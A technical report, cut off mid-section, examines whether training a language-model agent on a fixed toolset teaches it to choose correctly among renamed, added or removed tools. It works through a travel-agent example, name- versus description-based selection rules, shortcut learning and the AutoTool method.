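# Does training on a fixed set of tools teach a language model to choose among new ones?

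## How a language model is trained to choose tools

Tool use, or function calling, connects a large language model to outside software, which the model operates by writing structured text. On its own, the model only produces text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with probabilities that depend on the preceding text. It cannot look up today's fares or send an email. A tool is an external function that can do such things for it, such as a search engine, a database or a booking interface. In this report, an agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools and reading what they return.

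### One request, step by step

Suppose a traveller writes, "I have to be in Oslo by noon on Friday. Find me the cheapest flight from Lisbon and tell me whether to pack for snow." The agent has three tools. `search_tickets` takes two cities and a date and returns fares. `get_weather` takes a city and a date and returns a forecast. `web_search` takes any phrase and returns web pages.

*OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a benchmark on learning how tools behave by using them, defines a tool as a name, a description, a specification of its parameters, and an executable function. The model receives only the tool description, which is the text that states the tool's name, purpose, inputs and sometimes its outputs.

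The application that hosts the model sends it the traveller's message and the three tool descriptions. These three tools are the candidate list, the tools the model can choose from on this task. The model may first write some reasoning. It then writes a call, which consists of a name (`search_tickets`) and arguments (from Lisbon, to Oslo, on Thursday), and stops. The model "never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The application reads the call, runs the search and adds the fares to the conversation, and the model continues from there. It can now call `get_weather` for Oslo and write an answer once the forecast comes back. The application repeats this loop until the model replies without a call.

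The model's input never includes the code behind a tool, so the model cannot distinguish two ticket services with the same description until one of them has returned something. In this set-up, choosing a tool is ordinary text generation. The model chooses `search_tickets` when it gives the tokens of that name a higher probability than the tokens of the other names or of a plain answer with no call. Any training that changes those probabilities therefore affects the choice.

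### How the list reaches the model

With three tools, the application can put every description in the prompt. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the definitions go into the system message, the instructions that precede the conversation, in a syntax OpenAI has trained its models on. The definitions take up space there like any other text.

The inventory, meaning all the tools that exist in a deployment at a given time, is often far larger. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, an Anthropic engineering post from November 2025, describes a set-up in which five services, including GitHub and Slack, provide 58 tools. Their descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. Long lists also make the choice harder. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* reports that Claude's selection begins to degrade at 30 to 50 tools, and OpenAI suggests, as a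 rule of thumb, keeping fewer than 20 available at the start of a turn.

Developers therefore often put a retriever between the model and the full inventory. This is a search program that cuts the inventory down to a short list of candidates. It may match keywords or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. In Anthropic's version, the model starts with a search tool and a few tools that the developer keeps loaded. It writes a query such as "weather", and the search tool checks the names, descriptions and arguments of up to 10,000 other tools. By default, the search returns at most five matches with their full descriptions, and the model picks from those. In Anthropic's internal tests on large tool libraries, this raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Both models are now old, and the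 newer one, Opus 4.5, gained less.

When a system uses a retriever, the retriever first shortlists tools, and the model then chooses from that shortlist. If the retriever leaves out `search_tickets`, the model cannot choose it, however well it reads descriptions, so the system's failure may be unrelated to what the model learned.

Some researchers build the tools into the model instead. *ToolkenGPT* (2023) gives each tool an extra entry in the vocabulary, with its own learned vector, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. At every step the model can produce either a word or a tool as the next token. When it picks a tool, it switches to a separate mode, where a prompt with demonstrations of that tool guides it in writing the arguments. This design is compact, but a new tool has no token until someone trains one, which in systems of this type means fine-tuning the model on the tool's documentation,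 according to *LoSemB* (2025). Each tool is also learned independently, so the tokens capture no relation between tools, according to *ToolWeaver* (2026). Classifiers, which have one output per tool, also need retraining after any update to the tools, as the survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) notes.

In *AutoTool* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the model's own embedding layer turns the name and description of each tool *k* into a vector *e*ₖ. To select a tool, the model writes a short rationale and then a special token with a predicted vector *e*′. The probability of tool *k* is proportional to exp(−γ‖*e*′ − *e*ₖ‖²), so the tool whose vector is nearest to *e*′ is the most likely choice, and γ sets how strongly distance affects the probability. A new tool gets a vector without any training, but whether the model's prediction lands near the right new tool has to be tested empirically.

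### What the Model Context Protocol standardises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, provides a common interface between agents and outside services, replacing the connectors that developers previously had to write for each service. A server, such as a program that a ticket company runs in front of its database, offers tools. A client inside the agent's application requests them with `tools/list` and receives each tool's name, description and input format. To use a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, and receives a result or an error.

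The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows a server's list of tools to change over time and lets the server notify its clients to fetch it again. Tool names should be unique within a server but may repeat across servers. If two companies each offer a tool named `search`, the client should distinguish them, for instance by adding a prefix. The same ticket search can therefore reach a model under different names in different deployments.

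MCP is now very widely used. When its July 2026 version was announced, its main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026), and Claude's directory of connectors listed over 950 MCP servers (Anthropic, *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude*, 2026). But the standard covers only how tool descriptions and calls are sent. The model still has to choose which tool to use, and it may not have trained on any of the tools available to it.

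### Training by imitation and by reward

A model can use tools without special training if the prompt explains how, and much of the work in 2022 and 2023 relied on this. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write that this approach produced slow responses and brittle behaviour on long tasks, which led researchers to train models to use tools.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example sequences of reasoning and tool calls. An example for the Oslo request would contain the three tool descriptions, the traveller's message, the right calls with their results, and a good final answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, apart from the list of tools, such data looks much like the other data developers use to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Training raises the probability of each demonstrated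 token given the text before it, so a demonstration that calls `search_tickets` makes the model more likely to write that name after similar text.

The demonstrations often come from another model. For ToolLLM, an influential 2023 project, researchers had ChatGPT write instructions and matching call sequences for more than 16,000 real programming interfaces (Qi, Ma and colleagues, *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, 2026).

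In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts instead of imitating an example answer, and a reward for the outcome determines which attempts training reinforces. For the Oslo request, the reward might be 1 if the final answer names the cheapest flight that arrives in time and gives the right forecast, and 0 otherwise, perhaps with a little extra for calls in the correct format. Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the model attempt the same task several times and gives each attempt an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

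If two of four attempts succeed, the successes get +1 and the failures −1. The baseline comes from the group, so training doesn't need a "critic", the second model that older methods train to predict rewards. *SLEA-RL* (2026) describes this version for agents. *CriticSearch* (2025), which applies GRPO to a search agent, excludes the text that the search engine returned, so the model learns only from tokens it wrote itself.

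If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns essentially nothing from that task, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) explains. GRPO therefore cannot teach a model to call `search_tickets` if the model never tries it. This is one reason to run SFT before RL, as Zou and colleagues do.

### Selection, arguments and planning

Neither method gives the choice of tool special weight unless someone designs it to. In SFT, the tool's name is a few tokens among hundreds, and a reward for the outcome covers the whole attempt. Yet Qi and colleagues list several abilities that a tool-using agent needs: recognising that a task needs a tool, selecting one, generating valid parameters and using the result. They treat planning, or turning a goal into an ordered series of actions, as a separate capability.

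The traveller may get a bad answer for any of these reasons. If the agent looks for fares with `web_search` and quotes an old advertisement, it chose the wrong tool. If it calls `search_tickets` for Friday evening, it chose the right tool but gave it a wrong argument. If it fetches only Friday's forecast before looking at any flights, and the only affordable flight leaves on Wednesday, each call may be correct but the order is poor. A test that scores only the final answer doesn't distinguish between these three errors.

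Anthropic reports that the first two failures, choosing the wrong tool and filling in incorrect parameters, are the most common, especially when tools have names as similar as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. The two failures respond to different remedies. In the company's internal tests, adding sample calls to the tool descriptions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%, but that improvement may not carry over to choosing the right tool.

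Selection is harder to separate from planning, since deciding to look up flights before the weather involves both. Zou and colleagues divide each attempt into reasoning steps, selection steps, and steps that run the tool and take in its result. In the second phase of training, they update the model only on the selection steps. Most training doesn't separate the steps this way, so any improvement in overall success could come from better tool arguments or better plans, with no change in how the model selects tools.

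### Why training toolsets are usually closed

A person or program has to make each demonstration, and can only include tools that are available to it. A demonstration for `search_tickets` needs a description of the tool, a plausible request, a sequence of calls that works, and preferably a check that it worked. Data sets therefore cover the tools their makers collected. According to Zou and colleagues, earlier methods typically start with a predefined set of tools, assemble data that covers their use, and then fit the model to those tools with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL).

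RL also requires many tool calls. A thousand travel tasks, with eight attempts per task and three calls per attempt, require 24,000 calls in a single pass through the data. A live fare service would probably limit or charge for that traffic. Its prices would also change between attempts, so two identical attempts at a task could earn different rewards. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), who trained a small model on simple place searches and calculations, used a synthetic sandbox instead of real services because the random faults of real services would have added noise to their measurements.

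A developer may also want certain tools to stay fixed. Anthropic publishes standard interfaces for a few common jobs, such as running shell commands and editing files, and has trained Claude on thousands of successful sequences that use these exact interfaces. Anthropic says Claude calls these tools more reliably, and recovers from errors better, than it does with custom tools that do the same thing. The company gives no figures, and its claim is about calling tools rather than choosing them, but the claim implies that even a strong commercial model benefits from familiarity with a particular interface.

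A fixed training toolset is a closed set of tools that developers use throughout training. The set can be large, like ToolLLM's 16,000 interfaces, and each example can show the model a different handful of tools from it. An agent that sees the same candidate list in every example, such as `search_tickets`, `get_weather` and `web_search`, has trained under a stricter condition, which may well teach it something different.

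Training leaves the model with a selection rule, which is whatever computation takes it from a task and a list of candidate tools to a choice. Suppose developers train the travel agent on its three tools until it almost never picks the wrong one. Then the ticket company withdraws `search_tickets`, two competitors offer replacements with different names, one covering only trains, and the weather service stops forecasting more than a day ahead. Dynamic selection is the ability to keep choosing correctly through such changes without further training. Some expect good training on any fixed set to produce this ability, while Zou and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to a closed set of tools. Can training on a fixed set teach a selection rule that still works when the tools change, and if it can't do so dependably, what would training have to add?

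## Selection by name and selection by description

A language model acting as a travel agent that chooses correctly among its three training tools may have learned to match requests about flights with the name `search_tickets`, or it may compare each request with the tool descriptions. Both rules give the same answers while the tools stay as they were in training, but they can give different answers if the ticket company renames its search tool.

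### Three selection rules

Let *q* be the task and *C* the candidate list. Each tool *i* on the list has a name *n*ᵢ. The name is part of the tool description, so let *d*ᵢ stand for the rest of that text. A selection rule gives every listed tool a score *s*ᵢ, and the model chooses tool *i* with probability

P(*i* | *q*, *C*) = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the tools on the list. Statisticians call this a conditional logit model. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, use it to measure what sways current models when several tools would do the same job. The formula summarises a model's choices and leaves open how the model computes them.

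A name-based rule has the form *s*ᵢ = *s*(*q*, *n*ᵢ). It works like a lookup table that holds a number for each remembered name and kind of task. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how such a rule fails. A model trains with a function called `fetch_data` that retrieves user records from a database, and is later given a function with the same name that gets its data from an outside service. If the request resembles the old ones, the model may pick the function anyway. A model that picks an unfamiliar function such as `find_flights` because of what the words mean is instead treating the name as a very short description.

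A description-based rule has the form *s*ᵢ = *s*(*q*, *d*ᵢ). It computes each score from the text in the model's context and stores nothing about particular tools.

Under either rule the list matters a little, since the model can choose only from the tools on it. But the odds between two tools, exp(*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ), stay the same whatever other tools are listed. A list-dependent rule, *s*ᵢ = *s*(*q*, *d*ᵢ, *C*), lets those odds change with the list, as some tasks require. Suppose a fare tool accepts only an airline's internal route numbers, and a second tool returns those numbers. The fare tool is a better choice than `web_search` if the second tool is also listed, but useless otherwise.

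Dependence on the list can also be a defect when the order of the tools affects the choice. Li and colleagues include a term for a tool's position in the list when they calculate its score. When their candidates differed only in name, models often chose the first one listed. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *BiasBusters* that models rely on position when no tool clearly stands out.

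### Why the training data fit both rules

Suppose the scores for three requests are as follows.

| Request | `search_tickets`: fares between two cities on a date | `get_weather`: forecast for a city on a date | `web_search`: web pages for any phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest flight from Lisbon that reaches Oslo by noon on Friday | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Will it snow in Oslo on Friday? | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| What may I bring through Norwegian customs? | 0 | 0 | 3 |

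A name-based rule can store these nine numbers against the three names, and a description-based rule can compute the same numbers from how well each description fits the request. For example, a description about fares between two cities fits a request for a flight, while one about forecasts does not. Both rules give `search_tickets` a probability of e³/(e³ + e⁰ + e¹), or about 84%, for the flight request, ignoring the option of answering without a call.

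For any rule that selects tools by description, there is a rule that selects by name and makes the same choices on a fixed training toolset. In such a toolset, each name *n* always has the same description, δ(*n*). Take any description-based score *s*_D and define a name-based score by *s*_N(*q*, *n*) = *s*_D(*q*, δ(*n*)). The two scores are equal for every tool, so the two rules choose with the same probabilities from any list drawn from the toolset. Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the demonstrated tool, so the penalty is the same for both rules. In reinforcement learning, equal probabilities lead to the same attempts on average and so to the same expected reward. A name-based score can also be converted into an equivalent description-based one, provided no two tools share a description.

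More travel requests that use the same three tools cannot show which rule the model has learned, because both rules choose the same tool for every such request. The same is true of held-out requests that use these tools, so a model could score 100% on them with either rule.

A real model may also mix the two. Let its score be *w*·*s*_N + (1 − *w*)·*s*_D, where *w* is the weight on remembered names. If *s*_N and *s*_D are equal on the training data, *w* cancels out, and every value of *w* from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

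### Two meanings of "fixed"

In the looser sense of "fixed", the full set of tools stays the same but each request can offer a different subset, so one travel request might come with all three tools and another with only `get_weather` and `web_search`. The model then has to check which tools are available. When `search_tickets` is missing, the demonstrations use `web_search` to find fares, so training also teaches part of the ranking below the first choice. If the application shuffles the list, a rule based on position fails in training, which discourages the model from using it. The name-based rule still works in all these cases, because it needs only a ranking of names.

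*GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) builds training data that vary the list in this way. Each example contains a toolset, a query, the right tool and the right call, and the same query appears with different toolsets. In one example, the user asks for the best restaurants in New York City and the cuisines they serve. If no tool on the list is useful, the right choice is `generate_response`, which stands for answering directly. If the only useful tool is a weak one that returns ten restaurants but no cuisines, the model should choose it. When a strong tool that returns both is added, the model should switch to that. A single fixed order gives the right choice in every case: strong tool, weak tool, direct answer, everything else. For queries and tools it trained on, the model could memorize that order by tool name.

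A fixed set in the stricter sense, with the same candidate list in every example, leaves much more undetermined about what the model learns. If `search_tickets` always comes first, choosing the first tool and choosing `search_tickets` give the same result. The demonstrations show the best tool for each request but not the second best. If every request has a suitable tool, the examples don't teach the model to decline. The model can also learn to write `search_tickets` after any question about flights without using the list, in which case deleting all three descriptions from the prompt wouldn't reduce its accuracy on those questions.

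In a study, training on "a fixed set of tools" may refer to either condition. A model trained with the same list every time may fail because it ignores the list, and such a failure is weak evidence about models trained on thousands of tools in changing combinations.

### Changes that separate the rules

To find out which rule a model has learned, we must give it a tool whose name and description were never paired in training. Five changes to the travel tools create such a pairing or something close to it. The table shows what a model following each rule would choose for the Lisbon flight. It assumes that a name-based rule gives a score of 0 to any name not seen in training, and that answering without a call scores 0.5 under both rules. The last column shows how small the weight on names must be for a mixed rule to produce the right choice.

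| Change | Name-based choice | Description-based choice | Right choice requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename `search_tickets` to `tool_2c9` | `web_search` | `tool_2c9` | *w* < 2/3 |
| Swap the descriptions and functions of `search_tickets` and `get_weather` | `search_tickets`, which now returns a forecast | `get_weather`, which now returns fares | *w* < 1/2 |
| Remove `search_tickets` | `web_search` | `web_search` | any *w* |
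| Add `trip_finder`, which also filters by arrival time (description score 4) | `search_tickets` | `trip_finder` | *w* < 1/4 |
| Offer no suitable tool: `search_tickets` now covers only Portuguese trains (description score 0), and `web_search` is gone | `search_tickets` | no call | *w* < 1/6 |

After the renaming, for instance, the right tool scores 3(1 − *w*) and `web_search` still scores 1, so the model chooses correctly if *w* is below 2/3. After the swap, the right tool still scores 3(1 − *w*), but its rival has the familiar name and scores 3*w*, so *w* must be below 1/2. A model with *w* = 0.6 would pass the renaming test and fail the swap. These scores are invented, and others would move the thresholds, but a model that survives one change may not survive another, and a renaming test alone can understate how heavily a model relies on names.

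Removing a tool exposes a model that was trained with the same list every time and ignores the current one, because that model will call a tool that no longer exists. It does not distinguish the name-based rule from the description-based one, because both fall back on `web_search`. The test is sharper if a replacement with an unfamiliar name is added at the same time, as usually happens when a company retires a service.

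The list-dependent rule's predictions here depend on which version of the rule is used. A version that compares each description with the others would match the description-based column in all five rows. Distinguishing it from a plain description-based rule would require adding or removing a tool that another tool depends on, such as the source of the route numbers. Reordering the list reveals a version that selects tools by their position.

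Researchers have already made most of these changes. Lv and colleagues rename tools at three levels: they add a meaningless suffix, substitute a synonym, or use a random identifier. The synonym is the weakest test of memory, because a model can still use the new name's meaning. They also keep a tool's familiar name while its description forbids using it, and they add a tool that does the work of a chain of older ones. Blankenstein and colleagues replace every name with a random string of 20 characters, shuffle names among tools, and swap the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in a group. Every tool in a group can answer the request, so no choice is a mistake, and a shift in a model's choices shows which text influences it.

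Let *t*\*(*q*, *C*) be the tool on list *C* that actually serves task *q* best, or no call if none serves it. A model selects dynamically to the extent that, without further training, it chooses *t*\*(*q*, *C*′) on lists *C*′ made from *C* by renaming, swapping, removing, adding or altering tools, alone or in combination. The description-based rule meets this standard only where descriptions are accurate and detailed enough to tell the tools apart. For example, if the train company still advertises "fares between two cities", a model that reads the description carefully will make the wrong call.

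Such changes are common in practice. In a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, Li and colleagues found 169 records named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters. An agent trained with one `send_email` will often encounter another that expects different inputs. These tools still do roughly the same job, so the finding is better evidence that tools with the same name can have different descriptions than that names mislead about purpose.

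### Shortcuts and single environments

This problem predates tool-using agents. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout can't show which rule it learned. The network had learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

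In the travel example, names correspond to location and descriptions to shape. Swapping two descriptions resembles what Geirhos and colleagues call a cue-conflict test, such as a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks label an elephant. They attribute a network's preference for one rule over another to its inductive bias, the combined effect of its architecture, training data, objective and the way it learns. They note that the most common objective for classifiers encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

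A model can learn to select tools by name even if doing so scores no better in training than selecting by description. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, distinguish two ways in which a model that tests well can fail in use. In a structural failure, the undesirable cue carries extra information in the training data, so the best-scoring model must use it. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. In an underspecified problem, a sound rule would score just as well, but the data lack the cases that would favour it. They call this a lack of positivity, meaning that some relevant combinations never occur. A fixed toolset with accurate descriptions is underspecified in this sense, because `search_tickets` never appears with the description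 of a weather service.

When tool descriptions are poor, training itself can push a model to select by name. Suppose two ticket services have the same description, but one of them often returns stale fares. Reinforcement learning will reward the model for remembering the name of the better one, and a model that selected by description alone would earn less reward. The remembered name is useful only until the services change.

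D'Amour and colleagues trained models several times, changing only the random seed, in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and the prediction of outcomes from health records. The models scored similarly on ordinary held-out data but differed on tests designed to probe the rules they had learned. So even if one travel agent copes with a renamed tool, another trained the same way may not. The paper also describes contrastive evaluation, in which one modifies a single input and checks whether the output changes as it should. The five changes make this kind of test possible.

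Statisticians have studied the same gap as a problem of learning from one environment, meaning data gathered under one set of conditions. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) look for sets of variables that predict an outcome in the same way in every environment, and keep only the variables that all such sets share. With a single environment, even the empty set passes, so the method identifies no variables. Adding environments can only add to the variables it identifies. Their theorems mainly concern linear models, which language models are not, but the same reasoning applies. With one toolset, "name" and "description" each predict the right choice perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer either.

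A second environment must follow a different distribution from the first. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a classifier that recognises cows by green pasture. If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the difference shows that the link between cow and pasture is unstable. Two random subsets of the same photographs would not show this, because both follow the same distribution. Randomly splitting travel requests into training and test sets likewise produces only one environment. A toolset of 16,000 interfaces is also a single environment, in the respect that matters here, if each interface keeps one name and one description throughout.

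Even training on a second deployment may not rule out a name-based rule. If the ticket search is called `search_tickets` in one deployment and `find_fares` in the other, the rule can store both names with a score of 3. But if `get_weather` returns fares in the second deployment, the same request comes with the same names and has a different right answer, so no rule that uses only the request and the names can fit both cases. Training on varied tools can rule out memorised names through such contradictions, or by using so many names for each job that memorising them is no longer worthwhile.

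### What a pretrained model brings to training

The argument so far treats every rule that fits the data as equally available to the model. The main objection is that a language model has already learned from an enormous amount of text in which descriptions mean something, so it may match requests to descriptions before it sees its first tool demonstration. Training on a fixed toolset might then strengthen this existing rule. The underdetermination argument is compatible with this. It shows that the training data fit more than one rule, so which rule the model follows depends on what it had already learned and on how it learns.

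Experiments on older and much smaller models show that pretraining can lead a model to favor a grammatical rule over a surface cue, but only with a large amount of text. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, on sentences that a grammatical rule and a surface rule sorted equally well. In one task, every sentence with a main verb ending in "-ing" also had "the" before "a", and no other sentence had either feature. They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Across 20 such tasks, models pretrained on up to a billion words tended to follow the surface rule, even though separate tests showed that they could detect the grammatical feature. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words favored the grammatical rule with some regularity.

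A model's ability to understand a description therefore doesn't prove that it will use the description when the name is enough. Current models have trained on far more text than RoBERTa, which supports the objection, but a model can still represent a feature without relying on it. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with ones that contradicted the surface cue. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to switch away from the cue.

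Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found a similar pattern with rewards. They trained GPT-2 to write positive text when a prompt had a certain feature and negative text otherwise. In one task the feature was a film rating above 6 out of 10, and the word "review" appeared in exactly the same prompts. When two features always appeared together in training, the model tended to rely on the one that was easier to extract, meaning the one a classifier learned to detect more readily. The harder the intended feature was to extract, the more counterexamples the model needed before it stopped relying on the other one. Counterexamples had to make up about 1% of the training data in one task, 5% in another and 50% in a third.

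It is not obvious whether tools are easier to select by name or by description. A name is a short, unvarying string that the model must write in its call anyway. Matching a request to a description requires comparing meanings, but large language models do that well. Which is easier could depend on whether the toolset has three clearly distinct descriptions or fifty long, similar ones.

Experiments on models that have not been narrowed to one toolset give the objection some support. Blankenstein and colleagues found that the strongest influence they could identify on selection was how closely a tool's text matched the request in meaning, and Li and colleagues found that changing a tool's name generally mattered less than changing its parameters. Both studies offered models a choice among tools that could all do the job, so neither shows what a model does when a familiar name belongs to the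 wrong tool. Blankenstein and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, on about 3.5 million tokens filled with the details of a single tool, and its preference for that tool grew. A model that initially tends to choose by description can therefore still come to prefer particular tools through repetition, and training on a fixed toolset involves a lot of repetition.

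## The argument that a fixed training toolset is enough

Zou and colleagues make the most explicit case that training repeatedly on the same tools need not matter. They train their system, AutoTool, on 460 tools and then let it choose from 1,346, of which 886 never appeared in training. In an appendix they write that "an evolving toolset is not required during training". Although they also warn against overfitting to a closed set of tools, they say the training tools don't have to change because AutoTool learns dynamic selection by matching vectors to pick tools.

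### How AutoTool picks a tool

AutoTool's agent, as described earlier, writes a rationale and then a special "anchor" token with a predicted vector *e*′, which the system compares with each tool's vector *e*ₖ. For the Lisbon request, the rationale might be that the agent needs fares for a particular date, which a ticket database would have. Written out in full, the probability of tool *k* is

P(*k*) = exp(−γ‖*e*′ − *e*ₖ‖²) / Σⱼ exp(−γ‖*e*′ − *e*ⱼ‖²),

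where the sum runs over the current toolset.

Suppose γ is 1 and the squared distances from *e*′ to `search_tickets`, `web_search` and `get_weather` are 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0. The exponentials are 0.819, 0.607 and 0.135, which add up to 1.561, so `search_tickets` gets 0.819/1.561, or about 52%. The deployment then adds `trip_finder`, at a squared distance of 0.1, and later four near-copies of `web_search`.

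| Tool | Squared distance | Three tools | With `trip_finder` | With four copies of `web_search` as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `trip_finder` | 0.1 | – | 37% | 18% |
| `search_tickets` | 0.2 | 52% | 33% | 17% |
| `web_search` | 0.5 | 39% | 25% | 12% |
| Four copies of `web_search` | 0.5 each | – | – | 50% together |
| `get_weather` | 2.0 | 9% | 5% | 3% |

`trip_finder` becomes the most likely choice as soon as it is added to the toolset, with no further training. This ability to choose new tools without retraining is the main argument for AutoTool, and a classifier with one output per tool lacks it.

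The last column shows a weakness. Adding a tool doesn't change the odds between any two others, so each new copy takes probability from every other tool in proportion. `trip_finder` is still the nearest tool, but the system now picks some form of web search 62% of the time. Copies of `trip_finder` would be harmless, because any of them could do the job.

A larger γ reduces the problem. At γ = 10, `trip_finder` would keep about 69% of the probability in the same crowded list. A larger inventory also lowers the best tool's probability, even without duplicates. If the best tool is at distance 0.1 and every other tool is at 1.0, then at γ = 10 the best tool gets 95% of the probability among 460 tools and 86% among 1,346. Zou and colleagues give no value for γ, so it is hard to tell how much either effect matters in their system. Always taking the nearest tool would avoid both effects, but their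 formula is for sampling.

### Two phases of training

The training data consist of 200,000 examples. Zou and colleagues began with existing solutions to mathematical, scientific, programming, search and image tasks. These solutions contained tool calls, and the researchers had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, write a justification for each one. A language model judge then removed justifications that led to the wrong tool, and DeepSeek-R1 edited the remaining text into continuous solutions.

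The first phase trains the model to imitate these solutions through SFT, then trains it further with GRPO, to make its reasoning stable and correctly formatted. The second phase trains only the selection steps. The model makes eight attempts at each question, and each selection step receives the sum of two scores, one from a reward model that grades the rationale and one for whether the final answer obtained with that tool is correct. An attempt's reward, *R*, is the average of these sums over its selection steps.

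The second phase treats the attempts as a ranking, using Plackett–Luce, a statistical model for ranked data. Each attempt has a probability of coming first proportional to exp(*R*). Second place is then filled from the remaining attempts in the same way, and so on. With three attempts that earned rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best comes first with probability e²/(e² + e + 1), or 67%, and the second-best then beats the worst with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%. The probability that all three are ranked in order of reward is therefore about 49%.

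Eight attempts have 40,320 possible rankings, too many to train on directly for every question. Zou and colleagues prove that a policy (a model's probabilities over attempts) is optimal for their reward objective exactly when it implies the same rankings as the optimal policy. They can therefore train on a simpler target that gives each attempt a share proportional to π_old · exp(*R*/β), where π_old is the attempt's probability under the previous version of the model and β sets how strongly training discourages departures from that version. If the three attempts were equally likely before, their targets are 67%, 24% and 9% with β = 1, while β = 0.5 raises the best attempt's target to 87%.

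In this method, "ranking" means ranking attempts at a question, not the whole toolset. Training can teach the model that an attempt with the fare tool went better than one with the weather tool, but it gives no information about tools outside the 460 used in training. The theorem concerns only the training objective. Any ability AutoTool has with the other 886 tools has to come from the matching step.

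### The argument in three premises

The case can be written as an argument:

1. The agent chooses by comparing a representation of what it needs with representations of the tools' descriptions.
2. The description of a new tool gets a representation close to the needs that the tool serves.
3. Training on the 460 tools teaches the agent to represent its needs in general, instead of reproducing the representations of those 460 tools.
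4. Therefore the agent can choose correctly among new tools, although its training toolset never changed.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold closely enough, because the model would then select a new tool on the same basis as an old one. The premises are empirical claims, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Does the agent choose by matching?

AutoTool's formula guarantees much of this, because no tool has an output of its own and the system can recompute every vector when a description changes. But the vector also covers the tool's name, so a match could still depend heavily on a familiar name. In the AutoTool paper's worked example, the prompt lists a code interpreter, a program that reads text in images, and a search interface, and the agent solves a puzzle by writing out the names of the first two as ordinary text. The example doesn't show how a written name relates to the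 predicted vector. This raises a further doubt, because Zou and colleagues themselves warn that generating names directly can fail on unseen tools.

Most agents have no anchor token and choose a tool by generating its name. Their behaviour partly supports the premise. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled the descriptions of tools and their parameters, an average of about 45% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's choices moved to a different tool. Scrambling names alone had smaller and less consistent effects. Yet a regression on seven features of the tools, including how closely the description matched the request, explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each one. Since every tool in a group could do the job, some of the unexplained variation may be harmless tie-breaking.

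*Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes a way to get one vector per tool by averaging the model's internal state at the end of a few requests that need that tool. Comparing a new request's internal state with these vectors predicts which tool the request needs. Adding the difference between two tools' vectors to the internal state made models switch to the other tool's full name in 56–78% of held-out pairs, depending on the model. This is good evidence that ordinary models choose in something like a space of tools. However, each vector came from example requests, which a new tool doesn't have, and the experiment doesn't establish that a new tool's description alone would produce the right vector.

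*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) found that a model can locate the right description and still call the wrong tool. Chen studied attention, the weights that control how much each part of the prompt affects the next token, in three models on 900 function-calling tasks. The models chose wrongly on 198 of them. In 80% of those failures, the right tool's entry in the list received more attention than any other tool's, compared with 21% expected by chance. Moving the right tool to the top of the list fixed only 18% of the failures, whereas artificially increasing attention to it fixed 91%.

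As a control in the same experiment, Chen increased attention to the right tool's entry but left out its name. This fixed only 44% of failures and made 39% of the previously correct choices wrong. With the name included, 3% of the correct choices became wrong. The final step from a matched description to a call thus seems to depend on the name tokens, at least in these small models. AutoTool's anchor token could help here because it replaces writing a name with a distance calculation.

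### Do new descriptions land in the right place?

The best support for this premise comes from models that use tools from documentation alone. In 2023, developers usually taught a model a new tool by putting worked demonstrations in the prompt. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, tested whether documentation could replace the demonstrations. They renamed 200 commands from Google's cloud software so that the models could not have seen them before. For example, `gcloud compute create` became `llmvm compute make`. Each of 50 questions required at least two commands, and a simple keyword search selected the documentation pages to put in the prompt.

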